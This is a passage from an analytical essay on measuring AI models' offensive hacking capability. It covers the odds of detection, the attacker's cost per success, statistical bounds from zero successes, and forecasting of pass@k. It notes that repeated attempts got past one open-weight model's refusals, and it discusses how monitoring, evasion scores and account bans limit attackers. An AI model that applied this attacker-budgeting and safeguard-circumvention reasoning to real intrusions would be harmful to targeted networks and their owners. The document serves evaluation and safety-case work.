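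A long attack can also hide what a model can do. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a result does not show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also does not show how the model would have done on the steps it never reached. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers. An evaluator could start some attempts partway through the range to test the later steps directly. These attempts would also represent an attacker who gets past the difficult step with human help.

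"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alert. In the terms used above, d is zero by design. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks and says it cannot be sure how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

Putting the 60 percent completion rate into the exposure formula as p and adding a guess for d would be wrong. The successful attempts may have included actions that a security team would have noticed, so p could be lower on a defended network. An agent told to avoid detection might also behave differently. Evaluators could learn more by installing ordinary monitoring that records alerts without acting on them, then counting the alerts that came before each success.

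### A harder network without a security team

Zero Energy has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its builders planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

The range ran automated protection on its computers, so the models overcame some defences. But no security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. On a real network, a security team would have had that long to notice and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology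 officer, who cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

There is some evidence that models have become better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's evasion score was 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so this does not contradict the result on Zero Energy.

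A model can become more dangerous to a monitored target without becoming stealthier. If d stays at 20 percent while p rises from 1 to 30 percent, the chance of success before exposure rises from 5 to 68 percent. A developer who argues that monitoring protects live targets would need to repeat the calculation for each new model, even if the evasion score has not changed.

A success on an undefended range may not carry over to a company with a good security team, but a failure there is more informative than one on a defended range, because nobody stopped the agent. Zero Energy has no defenders, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on it support a claim of inability better than if a security team had repeatedly removed it from the network, provided that AISI gave it enough attempts and tokens.

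### When the provider cuts off the attempts

A model's provider can also limit the number of attempts. *OpenAI's path to astra* lists several protections against misuse, including training the model to refuse, using classifiers to detect harmful use, and later detecting and disrupting attackers. A provider that notices someone repeatedly trying to exploit a program could close the account. This works even if the attacker has a private copy of the target, because every attempt still goes through the provider's computers.

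An inability claim has to hold without safeguards such as monitoring and account bans, so these are not a reason to credit fewer attempts, even though a ban can stop an attacker as firmly as a locked login does. A ban works only while the provider keeps control of the model, whereas a lock on a water company's login page belongs to the target and would stop an attacker whatever model they used.

Providers lose that control when they publish a model's weights. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans can then no longer cover every user, because anyone can run a private copy. Training a model to refuse offers even less protection. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. An evaluator who recorded the first refusal as a failure would have mistaken a weak safeguard for a lack of ability.

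A developer can still use account bans in a safety case as part of an argument that its safeguards work. That argument needs its own evidence, for example on how many attempts an attacker typically makes before the provider notices and how easily they can return with a new account.

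## What a success costs the attacker

An attacker who works on a private copy of the target, with no provider to close the account, can keep trying until the money runs out. The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a success costs an average of $100 at $1 per attempt, but $100,000 at $1,000 per attempt, which is more than most people can afford.

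### Dividing the bill by the successes

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. The total includes failed attempts because the attacker pays for them too. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c / p.

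Irregular gives two examples from its private tests of a leading model. The first task involved a system that used cryptography incorrectly. The model succeeded in 1.7 percent of attempts, at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost 3.81 / 0.017, or about $224. In the second task, the model had to move between computers and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16 percent of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. The second task had a higher success rate, but each success cost more than four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks with such manageable costs as practically solved.

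Irregular sells evaluations and produced these figures itself. It also reports the success rates without the number of attempts. A rate of 4.16 percent would fit one success in 24 attempts. If that was the result, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.1 to 21 percent, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Evaluators who publish a cost per success should therefore also publish the number of successes.

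The figure also depends on what counts as a success. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent on JavaScript packages. The agent cost an average of $0.089 per package but $0.050 per valid exploit, because one package can yield several exploits. Neither average helps an attacker who needs to exploit one particular package, since the agent may be unable to do so however much the attacker spends.

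### From a budget to a number of attempts

An average hides how unlucky an attacker can be. Someone who spends $224 on Irregular's first task gets about 59 attempts and a 64 percent chance of at least one success, so more than a third of such attackers would have nothing to show for their money. If attempts are independent and Irregular's rates are right, better odds cost considerably more:

| Chance of at least one success | First task ($3.81 per attempt) | Second task ($40.18 per attempt) |
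|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 41 attempts, $156 | 17 attempts, $683 |
| 90 percent | 135 attempts, $514 | 55 attempts, $2,210 |
| 99 percent | 269 attempts, $1,025 | 109 attempts, $4,380 |

An evaluator can also start from the attacker's budget B, which pays for B / c attempts and gives a 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c) chance of at least one success. The $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow the technical non-expert pays for 262 attempts at Irregular's first task, which give a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The same amount pays for only 24 attempts at the second task, which give a 64 percent chance. A state with $1 million could make almost 25,000 attempts at the second task.

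The non-expert's $1,000 buys far more attempts on some tasks than on others. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one, so the non-expert could afford about 100 average attempts or at least 16 of the most expensive. With a limit of 1,000 rounds, Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. An evaluator who assumes the same number of attempts on every task will therefore overestimate how many the non-expert can afford on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

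Time matters less than money at this scale. A hundred two-hour attempts run one after another take just over eight days, well within the several weeks the non-expert has, and the attacker can also run attempts in parallel.

A thief's budget can grow during the attack, because stolen money can pay for more attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude models on 12 smart contracts, with eight attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated total of $35 million. Real attackers had already robbed these contracts, so all 12 were known to be exploitable, and a thief choosing new targets could not count on that. Still, someone who stole even a small part of that sum could pay for many more attempts. Anyone modeling the risk from a criminal with $1,000 should state whether that is the starting budget or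 the total for the whole attack.

### When checking costs more than trying

Irregular's formula counts only the cost of running the model. The attacker must also find out which attempts worked. Let v be the cost of running the verifier on one attempt and r the cost of having a person examine one accepted result. As before, f is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts. If it also accepts every real success, the expected cost of a confirmed success is

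(c + v + r(p + (1 − p)f)) / p

The term p + (1 − p)f is the share of attempts that someone has to examine. Take Irregular's first task, suppose that running the verifier costs almost nothing, and let r be $50, or half an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour:

| False-accept rate f | Running the model | Examining accepted results | Total per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $224 | $50 | $274 |
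| 1 percent | $224 | $79 | $303 |
| 10 percent | $224 | $339 | $563 |
| 30 percent | $224 | $917 | $1,141 |
| 100 percent | $224 | $2,941 | $3,165 |

Checking becomes the larger expense once r multiplied by the share of accepted attempts exceeds c + v, which in this example happens when f is above about 6 percent. The last row describes an attacker who has no verifier and has to read every attempt. The 30 percent row is close to Heelan's search of the Linux kernel with o3. An attacker who can check attempts with a planted flag or a memory-error detector stays near the top rows of the table.

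Cheaper models make checking a larger share of the total cost. If an attempt at this task cost a tenth as much, running the model would cost $22 per success. Even with f at 1 percent, the attacker would spend more than three times that on examining results. Further price cuts would then save very little unless the verifier also improved.

When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for flaws, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed it while staff were still validating and reporting the first flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, eventually asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each report. An attacker has less to check than a company trying not to waste developers' time, because they can discard any crash that looks unpromising, but they still have to find one that leads to a working attack.

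Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a real campaign, GTG-1002, in which a skilled team used an AI model to support its intrusions. The operators routinely checked the model's output, which sometimes included vulnerabilities that did not exist. Irregular gives no figure for the cost of this checking.

Better models can reduce the work of checking by making fewer false reports. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview needs less human effort per finding than earlier models, partly because it can often write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. How much effort this saves depends on the target, though. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and made four false reports.

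### When to stop an attempt

The cost of a failed attempt depends on when someone stops it. On Irregular's second task, successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average, while failed ones must have cost about $42 because many continued to the limit of 1,000 rounds. If every success came before the attempt had cost $10, an attacker who stopped each attempt at that point would pay about $238 per success instead of $965.

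AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at different limits on sets of difficult hacking tasks. With a very low limit, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. As the limit rises, successes at first grow faster than the total cost, so the cost per success falls. The cost per success eventually rises again because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

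An imaginary task shows the pattern. For simplicity, every attempt uses its full limit:

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0 | $200 | Undefined |
| $5 | 2 | $500 | $250 |
| $10 | 8 | $1,000 | $125 |
| $20 | 10 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $40 | 10 | $4,000 | $400 |

An evaluator who used only the $40 limit would report a cost of $400 per success, more than three times what an attacker would pay at the best limit. A claim about what an attacker can afford should use the lowest point of the curve, which is $125 here.

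Evaluators can run one set of long attempts, record how much of the budget each had used when it succeeded, and calculate which would have succeeded under any lower limit. This works only if the agent behaves the same way whatever the limit is. In one variant of ExploitBench, which Cheng and colleagues describe, the scaffold warns the model to finish when it is running out of rounds. Evaluators could not tell from a shortened record of such an attempt what the model would have done if the warning had come earlier.

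AISI recommends finding the lowest point in cost per success to measure capability without overspending. This works well for a single task or a group of similar tasks but is risky for a mixed suite. In AISI's example, a model solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30 percent with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one. The lower limit uses about a quarter as many tokens per success but misses most of the tasks the model can solve. An evaluator who stopped there would learn the cost of only the easy successes and wrongly record the harder tasks as failures. The limit therefore has to be high enough to show what the model can do. The evaluator can then find the limit with the lowest cost per success for each task separately.

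### Searches with published bills

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 each. With only two successes, a 95 percent confidence interval for the cost per exploit runs from about $550 to $16,500. The exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage such an attack can do, so the $2,000 figure does not apply to breaking into an ordinary copy of Firefox.

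*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment a month later with Mythos Preview, again without the sandbox. The model produced 181 working exploits, but the paper does not give the cost. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. If both models used the same total number of tokens, the Mythos Preview run would have cost about $20,000, or $110 per exploit. In that case, the model's higher success rate would have far outweighed its higher price.

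Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and there were several dozen others. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would find it.

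The cost of a success on OpenBSD depends on what the attacker wanted. An attacker who needed that particular flaw would have paid up to $20,000, while one willing to accept any of, say, forty findings would have paid at most $500 for each, though many of those would have been useless for an attack. The scaffold directed the thousand runs to different files, so they can't be treated as repeated attempts at one task with a 0.1 percent success rate, or used to calculate how often another thousand runs would find something equally serious.

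Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports much cheaper successes on a smaller target. He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different defences. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Together they produced more than 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 four.

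The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 about 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and estimates that the true cost was closer to $150. The target, QuickJS, has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so these figures are of little use for estimating the cost of a browser exploit.

| Search | Attempts | Total cost | Result |
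|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox exploits | Several hundred | About $4,000 | 2 exploits |
| Mythos Preview, flaws in OpenBSD | 1,000 | Under $20,000 | 1 serious flaw, several dozen other findings |
| Mythos Preview, flaws in FFmpeg (video software) | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| GPT-5.2, hardest QuickJS scenario | 4 in parallel | About $150 | At least 1 exploit |

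Goemans and colleagues' non-expert could afford only the last of these bills, while a state could afford all of them. But the figures come from people who chose to publish, and a $20,000 search that found nothing makes a less interesting post, so a typical success probably costs more than these examples suggest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its models' reputation, although the Firefox result for Opus 4.6 was not flattering.

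A large number of findings can also reflect a large budget. Epoch AI notes that reports of serious flaws rose sharply after the release of Mythos Preview, but so did spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations searching their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The cost per finding would help settle this, if the organisations published what they spent.

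### Whose costs, and at what prices

An attacker's costs can differ from the evaluator's. Irregular points out that a sophisticated group can invest in its own tools and then pay less for each attempt, while a beginner who cannot reproduce the evaluator's scaffold will pay more. The choice of agent alone can make a large difference. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared four agents in five configurations each, on ten tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities. Average use ranged from about 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens per task across the combinations. Because an agent that uses fewer tokens may also succeed less often, an evaluator should compare agents by cost per success and use the lowest figure that the attacker in the risk model could plausibly achieve.

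A limit that is fair for comparing models can be wrong for judging risk. *ExploitBench* limits each attempt to 300 rounds but does not cap its cost, because its models' prices differ by a factor of about ten and a dollar cap would penalise the expensive ones. That makes sense for ranking skill, but an attacker has to pay those prices, so a claim that a model cannot carry out an attack also needs to include the cost, which *ExploitBench* records.

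Prices also change after the evaluation. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that later model costs $8 and $40, a little under a third as much. If an attempt used the same number of tokens and succeeded as often, a success that cost $965 at the old prices would cost $309 at the new ones. Irregular suggests repeating evaluations regularly or reporting tokens along with dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost later. A developer could also calculate how far prices would have to fall before the attacker in the risk model could afford a success. If a threefold drop would be enough, the claim may be out of date within a year.

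Differences in elicitation can make a success cost an attacker less or more than it cost the evaluator. An attacker may have a better agent. In ExploitBench's standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 never ran its own code on any of the 41 flaws, but it did so on one of them when the researchers used OpenAI's own command-line tool. The cost of a success on that flaw had been undefined, and the change of tool made it something an attacker could budget for. An attacker may also have less help than the evaluator's agent, since ExploitBench gives its agents the patch that fixes the flaw, and professional evaluators write better instructions than a data analyst with no hacking experience.

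Irregular suggests adding a buffer to the measured cost. An evaluator who measures $965 per success might assume a better-equipped attacker would pay a third or a tenth of that. Irregular does not say how large the buffer should be, and the right size probably depends on how much the evaluator's results were still improving when the work stopped. A buffer also can't be applied to a task with no successes, because there is no cost per success to reduce.

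### When money is not the limit

Irregular intends the measure for attackers who target many systems and accept that most attempts will fail. Irregular explicitly excludes a state that wants to enter one guarded system undetected. For such an attacker, the chance of succeeding before being detected matters more than the cost.

Money still affects the work an attacker can do in private. Heelan distinguishes tasks that an agent can solve offline, such as developing an exploit, from those that require a live system, such as moving through a network or staying hidden in it. His experiments provide much less evidence about the live tasks, and he thinks it is harder to improve results on them by using more tokens. For a covert operation, cost per success is a reasonable measure of how easily the attacker can obtain an exploit, but it does not measure what happens after they use it.

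The quality of the exploit also matters more in this setting. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, which makes reliability critical. Suppose a model can produce a $200 exploit that works on one use in five, or a $2,000 exploit that works almost every time. A criminal with hundreds of targets would buy the first kind, while a spy with one target would pay for the second. An evaluator who counts every working exploit as a success would therefore measure the wrong price for the spy.

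## What zero successes can show

If the model never solves a task, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success and can use only the number of failures. Ten failures in ten attempts make a high success rate unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate that would be high enough for a persistent attacker.

### The rule of three

With a success rate of p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, an evaluator rules out any p for which n failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05:

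p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 failures, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1934 paper by the statisticians Clopper and Pearson.

An attacker who makes k attempts at the highest remaining rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For an attacker with 100 attempts, this gives:

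| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Attacker's chance in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 26 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 3 percent |

An evaluator who makes as many attempts as the attacker and fails every time still cannot rule out that the attacker has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

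These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. An evaluator's expectations should depend on what they believed before the test. If they thought every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the chance of at least one success in k further attempts after n failures is k / (n + k + 1). After ten failures, an attacker with 100 attempts would therefore have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For a very hard task, low rates are more plausible from the start, so 90 percent is probably too high. But an evaluator who lowers the estimate for that reason is relying on a prior belief as well as the test.

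### How many failures a claim needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that an attacker with k attempts has less than a probability q of succeeding. The attacker's chance, 1 − 0.05^(k/n), must be no higher than q. Solving for n gives

n ≥ k × ln(20) / (−ln(1 − q))

The number of failures needed is therefore a fixed multiple of the attacker's attempts, about 28 if q is 10 percent and about 4 if q is 50 percent.

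| Attacker's attempts | Failures needed for q = 50 percent | For q = 10 percent | For q = 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 4,322 | 28,434 | 298,073 |

AISI paid $10 for an average long attempt. At that price, the 2,844 failures needed to rule out success by an attacker who spends $1,000 would cost about $28,000 for a single task.

The 5 percent risk of error also applies to each task separately. With 50 unsolved tasks, an evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence in all 50 claims at once can divide the 5 percent risk equally among them. This replaces ln(20) with ln(1,000) and requires 2.3 times as many attempts per task.

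### What the count of failures leaves out

A thousand failures count as a thousand pieces of evidence only if the attempts are independent. A model might be able to solve a task only if its instructions point it to the right part of the program, and only one wording in ten might do so. An evaluator who makes a thousand attempts with a single wording then has a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures, in which case the formula would put the success rate below 0.3 percent. An attacker who tries twenty wordings has an 88 percent chance of finding one that works. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that their own bounds can fail in this way when attempts share a hidden cause. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each failure.

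For zero successes to bound an attacker's success rate, the attacker must also have no better elicitation than the evaluator. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that a success rate depends on the whole set-up, so changing the prompt, the resource limit or the scorer changes the rate being measured. Thousands of failures with a limit of 10 million tokens place no bound on the success rate at 50 million.

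Finally, the grader must not miss any successes. If it misses half of them, the bound applies to half the true rate, so ten recorded failures are consistent with a true rate of up to 52 percent.

### Adding up the failures on many tasks

Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts per task, so they may try to combine evidence across tasks. Suppose a model fails ten times on each of 100 tasks. Counting these as 1,000 failures lowers the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate from 26 percent to 0.3 percent.

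That is a valid bound on the average success rate over the 100 tasks. It also limits the suite's average pass@100 to 26 percent, however much the rates differ between tasks. But as Milletarì and Kundu stress, the average does not reveal each task's own success rate. One task could have a rate of 26 percent and the other 99 a rate of zero, in which case an attacker who needed that task, or who could use any of the hundred, would almost certainly succeed. To apply the pooled bound to a particular task, the evaluator has to assume that the tasks are about equally hard for the model.

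Pooling is even more misleading if the evaluator looks at the results first and then pools only the unsolved tasks. If a model solves each of 100 tasks in 10 percent of attempts, about 35 will still be unsolved by chance after ten attempts at each. Those 35 tasks have 350 failures and no successes, so the formula puts their success rate below 0.9 percent when it is 10 percent. The evaluator can avoid this error by making new attempts at the unsolved tasks and counting only those. In this example, 350 new attempts would produce about 35 successes.

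### Predicting pass@k from a fitted curve

Evaluators can also use the tasks that the model sometimes solves to estimate how it would do on the rest. They assume that success rates across the suite follow a certain type of curve, fit the curve to the results and calculate pass@k from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who attributed the power law to the spread of success rates, proposed a way to estimate very low success rates. With n attempts per task, they cannot measure rates between zero and 1/n, but they can count the tasks that fall in that range. They then choose a curve for the distribution of success rates that puts the same share of tasks there. The estimated rates within that range depend on the curve they assume.

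Kazdan and colleagues found that this method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. An even simpler method, which extends a straight line through the measured values on a logarithmic plot, often predicted success rates above 100 percent. Their alternative assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The prediction is then

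pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. If α and β are both 1, the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

They also give harder problems more attempts. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. An easy problem soon has a success and gets few further attempts, since it hardly matters for large k whether a model solves it 25 or 75 percent of the time.

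Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking. They fitted the curve to a small sample of the attempts, predicted pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000 and compared the predictions with the full records. Their method's predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. It is unclear how few attempts the method needs, because the paper gives the total budget as 10 to 1,000 attempts in one place and 10,000 in another.

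In a simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 points for Schaeffer and colleagues' method with attempts divided evenly among the problems. However, the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution, so the assumed curve necessarily had the right shape.

Other forecasts have done fairly well on ordinary tasks. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to programming results with up to 32 attempts per problem, and its predictions for held-out results were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to the billions that a deployed model might receive. It assumes that the small set shows how the rarest cases behave, and it recommends checking this assumption as real usage comes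 in.

#### What the attempts cannot settle

Singh and Singh asked how much of such a forecast comes from the data and how much from the assumed curve. The simplest example of the problem is the two imaginary suites described earlier, one uniformly hard and the other all or nothing. With one attempt per task, both score about 10 percent, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not tell them apart. A second attempt at each task would, but some other pairs of suites would still be indistinguishable.

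Singh and Singh prove in general that if evaluators make n attempts at each task, the numbers of successes determine pass@k only for k up to n, apart from some special cases. For larger k, suites with different values of pass@k can produce exactly the same results, however many tasks they contain. Adding tasks makes estimates of pass@k for k up to n more precise, but determining it for larger k requires more attempts per task.

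They then calculated how wide the remaining range is, using the public records of 10,000 attempts per problem. The table shows the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and every value of that share that would fit the results of 16 attempts per problem:

| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), Llama-3-8B | 6.7 percent | 0.09 to 17 percent |
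| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1 percent | 0.003 to 7.6 percent |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama-3-70B | 0.21 percent | 0.21 to 0.48 percent |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 71 percent | 50 to 78 percent |

With 64 attempts per problem, the first range shrinks to between 6.6 and 6.8 percent, and the others also become very narrow. This is encouraging for evaluators who can run that many attempts, but the calculation leaves out the chance errors of a real suite. With just 100 to 150 tasks, Singh and Singh could guarantee only wide bounds.

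They also fitted a beta distribution to the expected results of 64 attempts per problem, without Kazdan and colleagues' uneven allocation. For the two MATH rows, it predicted that 8.7 and 4.3 percent of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with best estimates of 6.6 and 3.0 percent. For CodeContests, it predicted 72 percent, compared with 68. (The 68 percent estimate is lower than the 71 percent in the table because it allows a small chance of success on problems with no recorded success.) In these three cases the forecast made the model look weaker than it was, an error that could support a false claim of inability. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001 percent instead of 0.21, because one problem was far harder than all the others and the smooth curve did not capture it.

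All of these tests used mathematics, programming, jailbreak prompts or ordinary queries, and hacking tasks may have a different spread of success rates. Before relying on such a forecast, an evaluator could attempt each of a few dozen hacking tasks several hundred times and check whether the first sixteen attempts at each task predict the results of the rest.

### Scoring partial progress

An evaluator can also learn from how far failed attempts got. In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, the evaluator divides a task into steps, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four steps 10 percent of the time, the estimated success rate for the whole task is 1 in 10,000. Seeing one success would take about 10,000 complete attempts on average, but a hundred attempts at each step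 are enough for a rough estimate.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mostly multi-step questions for general-purpose assistants, and compared its estimates with the results of 100 complete runs per task. When a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true rate was within the method's 97.5 percent confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate was outside the interval on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents had reached the answer by routes that the milestones didn't include. An attacker cares only about the outcome, so this error again makes a claim of inability look better supported than it is.

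A related method, expert best-of-N, did worse. At each step, a human expert goes through the model's proposals from most to least likely and picks the first useful one. If that is the i-th proposal, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is only one half even when the first proposal is right. A model that always proposed the right action first would therefore get an estimate of about 0.1 percent on a ten-step task that it could solve every time.

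Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many step attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing a task might exceed 1 percent. They use a record from Phuong and colleagues' tests, in which two early Gemini models failed ten times at each of four steps. At 97.5 percent confidence, the attacker could make at least 169 attempts if every failure sends them back to the start (a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185), but only 10 if they keep the progress already made.

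The gap is large because an attacker who loses all progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one who keeps it needs four in total. Someone who can save the state of a private copy after each step keeps their progress, so an evaluator should use the lower number for resettable targets. Even the lower number is a good result from forty short tests. Without milestones, an evaluator would need 368 failures of the whole task to make the same claim about a single attempt. But the calculation assumes that there is no other route to the goal and that the prepared states are no harder for the agent than the ones it would reach by itself. The tests do not check either assumption, and Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the first.

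### Zero or one in ten thousand

Inability claims rest mostly on the tasks that a model never solved, and those are the tasks for which extrapolation has the least to work with. A success rate of zero and a rate of 1 in 10,000 produce almost the same results until the number of attempts is very large:

| Attempts | Chance that all fail if the rate is zero | Chance that all fail if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
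|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 100 percent | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 100 percent | 90 percent |
| 10,000 | 100 percent | 37 percent |
| 30,000 | 100 percent | 5 percent |

Whether a success rate of 1 in 10,000 matters depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Someone with 100 attempts has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a state that can pay for 25,000 attempts has a 92 percent chance.

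If an evaluator makes n attempts and an attacker makes k, zero successes are most misleading when the model's success rate per attempt is roughly between 1/k and 1/n. At a much higher rate, the evaluator would probably have seen a success, and at a much lower rate, the attacker would probably fail too. If the evaluator makes 10 attempts and the attacker makes 100, this range is about 1 to 10 percent. At a 3 percent success rate, the evaluator has a 74 percent chance of seeing no successes, while the attacker has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

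Fitting a curve cannot show whether an unsolved task is impossible, because the choice of curve already assumes an answer. A beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so it predicts that pass@k will approach 100 percent on any suite as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated suite in which half the problems have a success rate of 30 percent and the other half are impossible. With too few attempts at the impossible half, their method cannot distinguish those problems from hard ones, and it overestimates pass@k. An evaluator can add a separate group of impossible tasks to the model, but must then know how large that group is.

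Even 10,000 attempts per task cannot settle whether a task is impossible for a model or success is just very rare. In the CodeContests records, 87 of the 140 problems had no successes. After 1,000 attempts, 71 percent of the suite would remain unsolved if all 87 are impossible, compared with 68 percent if each has a success rate of about 1 in 20,000. Singh and Singh decline to infer that the rate is zero. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure rates below 1 in 10,000, which limits how far they can test their predictions.

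An evaluator can move attempts from solved tasks to unsolved ones. If a budget of 1,000 attempts is split evenly across 100 tasks, success rates of up to 26 percent remain possible on each unsolved task. If the model solves 60 of the tasks in an average of two attempts, and the evaluator stops trying each one once it is solved, the other 40 can have 22 attempts each, which lowers the bound to 13 percent within the same budget. The usual formula for pass@k no longer applies, because it requires the same number of attempts at every task regardless of the results, but the bound for each unsolved task remains valid.

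## How many attempts to credit

No finite test can rule out success in unlimited attempts, so an evaluator who claims that a model cannot do something has to choose how many attempts the attacker gets. Published tests allow between one and 30 attempts. Few evaluators explain their number or base it on what an attacker could do.

### The numbers in use

Wei and colleagues listed the attempts per task in seven earlier evaluations, five of which allowed more than one. The last column shows what each number would mean for a task that a model solves in 5 percent of its attempts:

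| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (2024) | 3 | 14 percent |
| NYU CTF (2024) | 5 | 23 percent |
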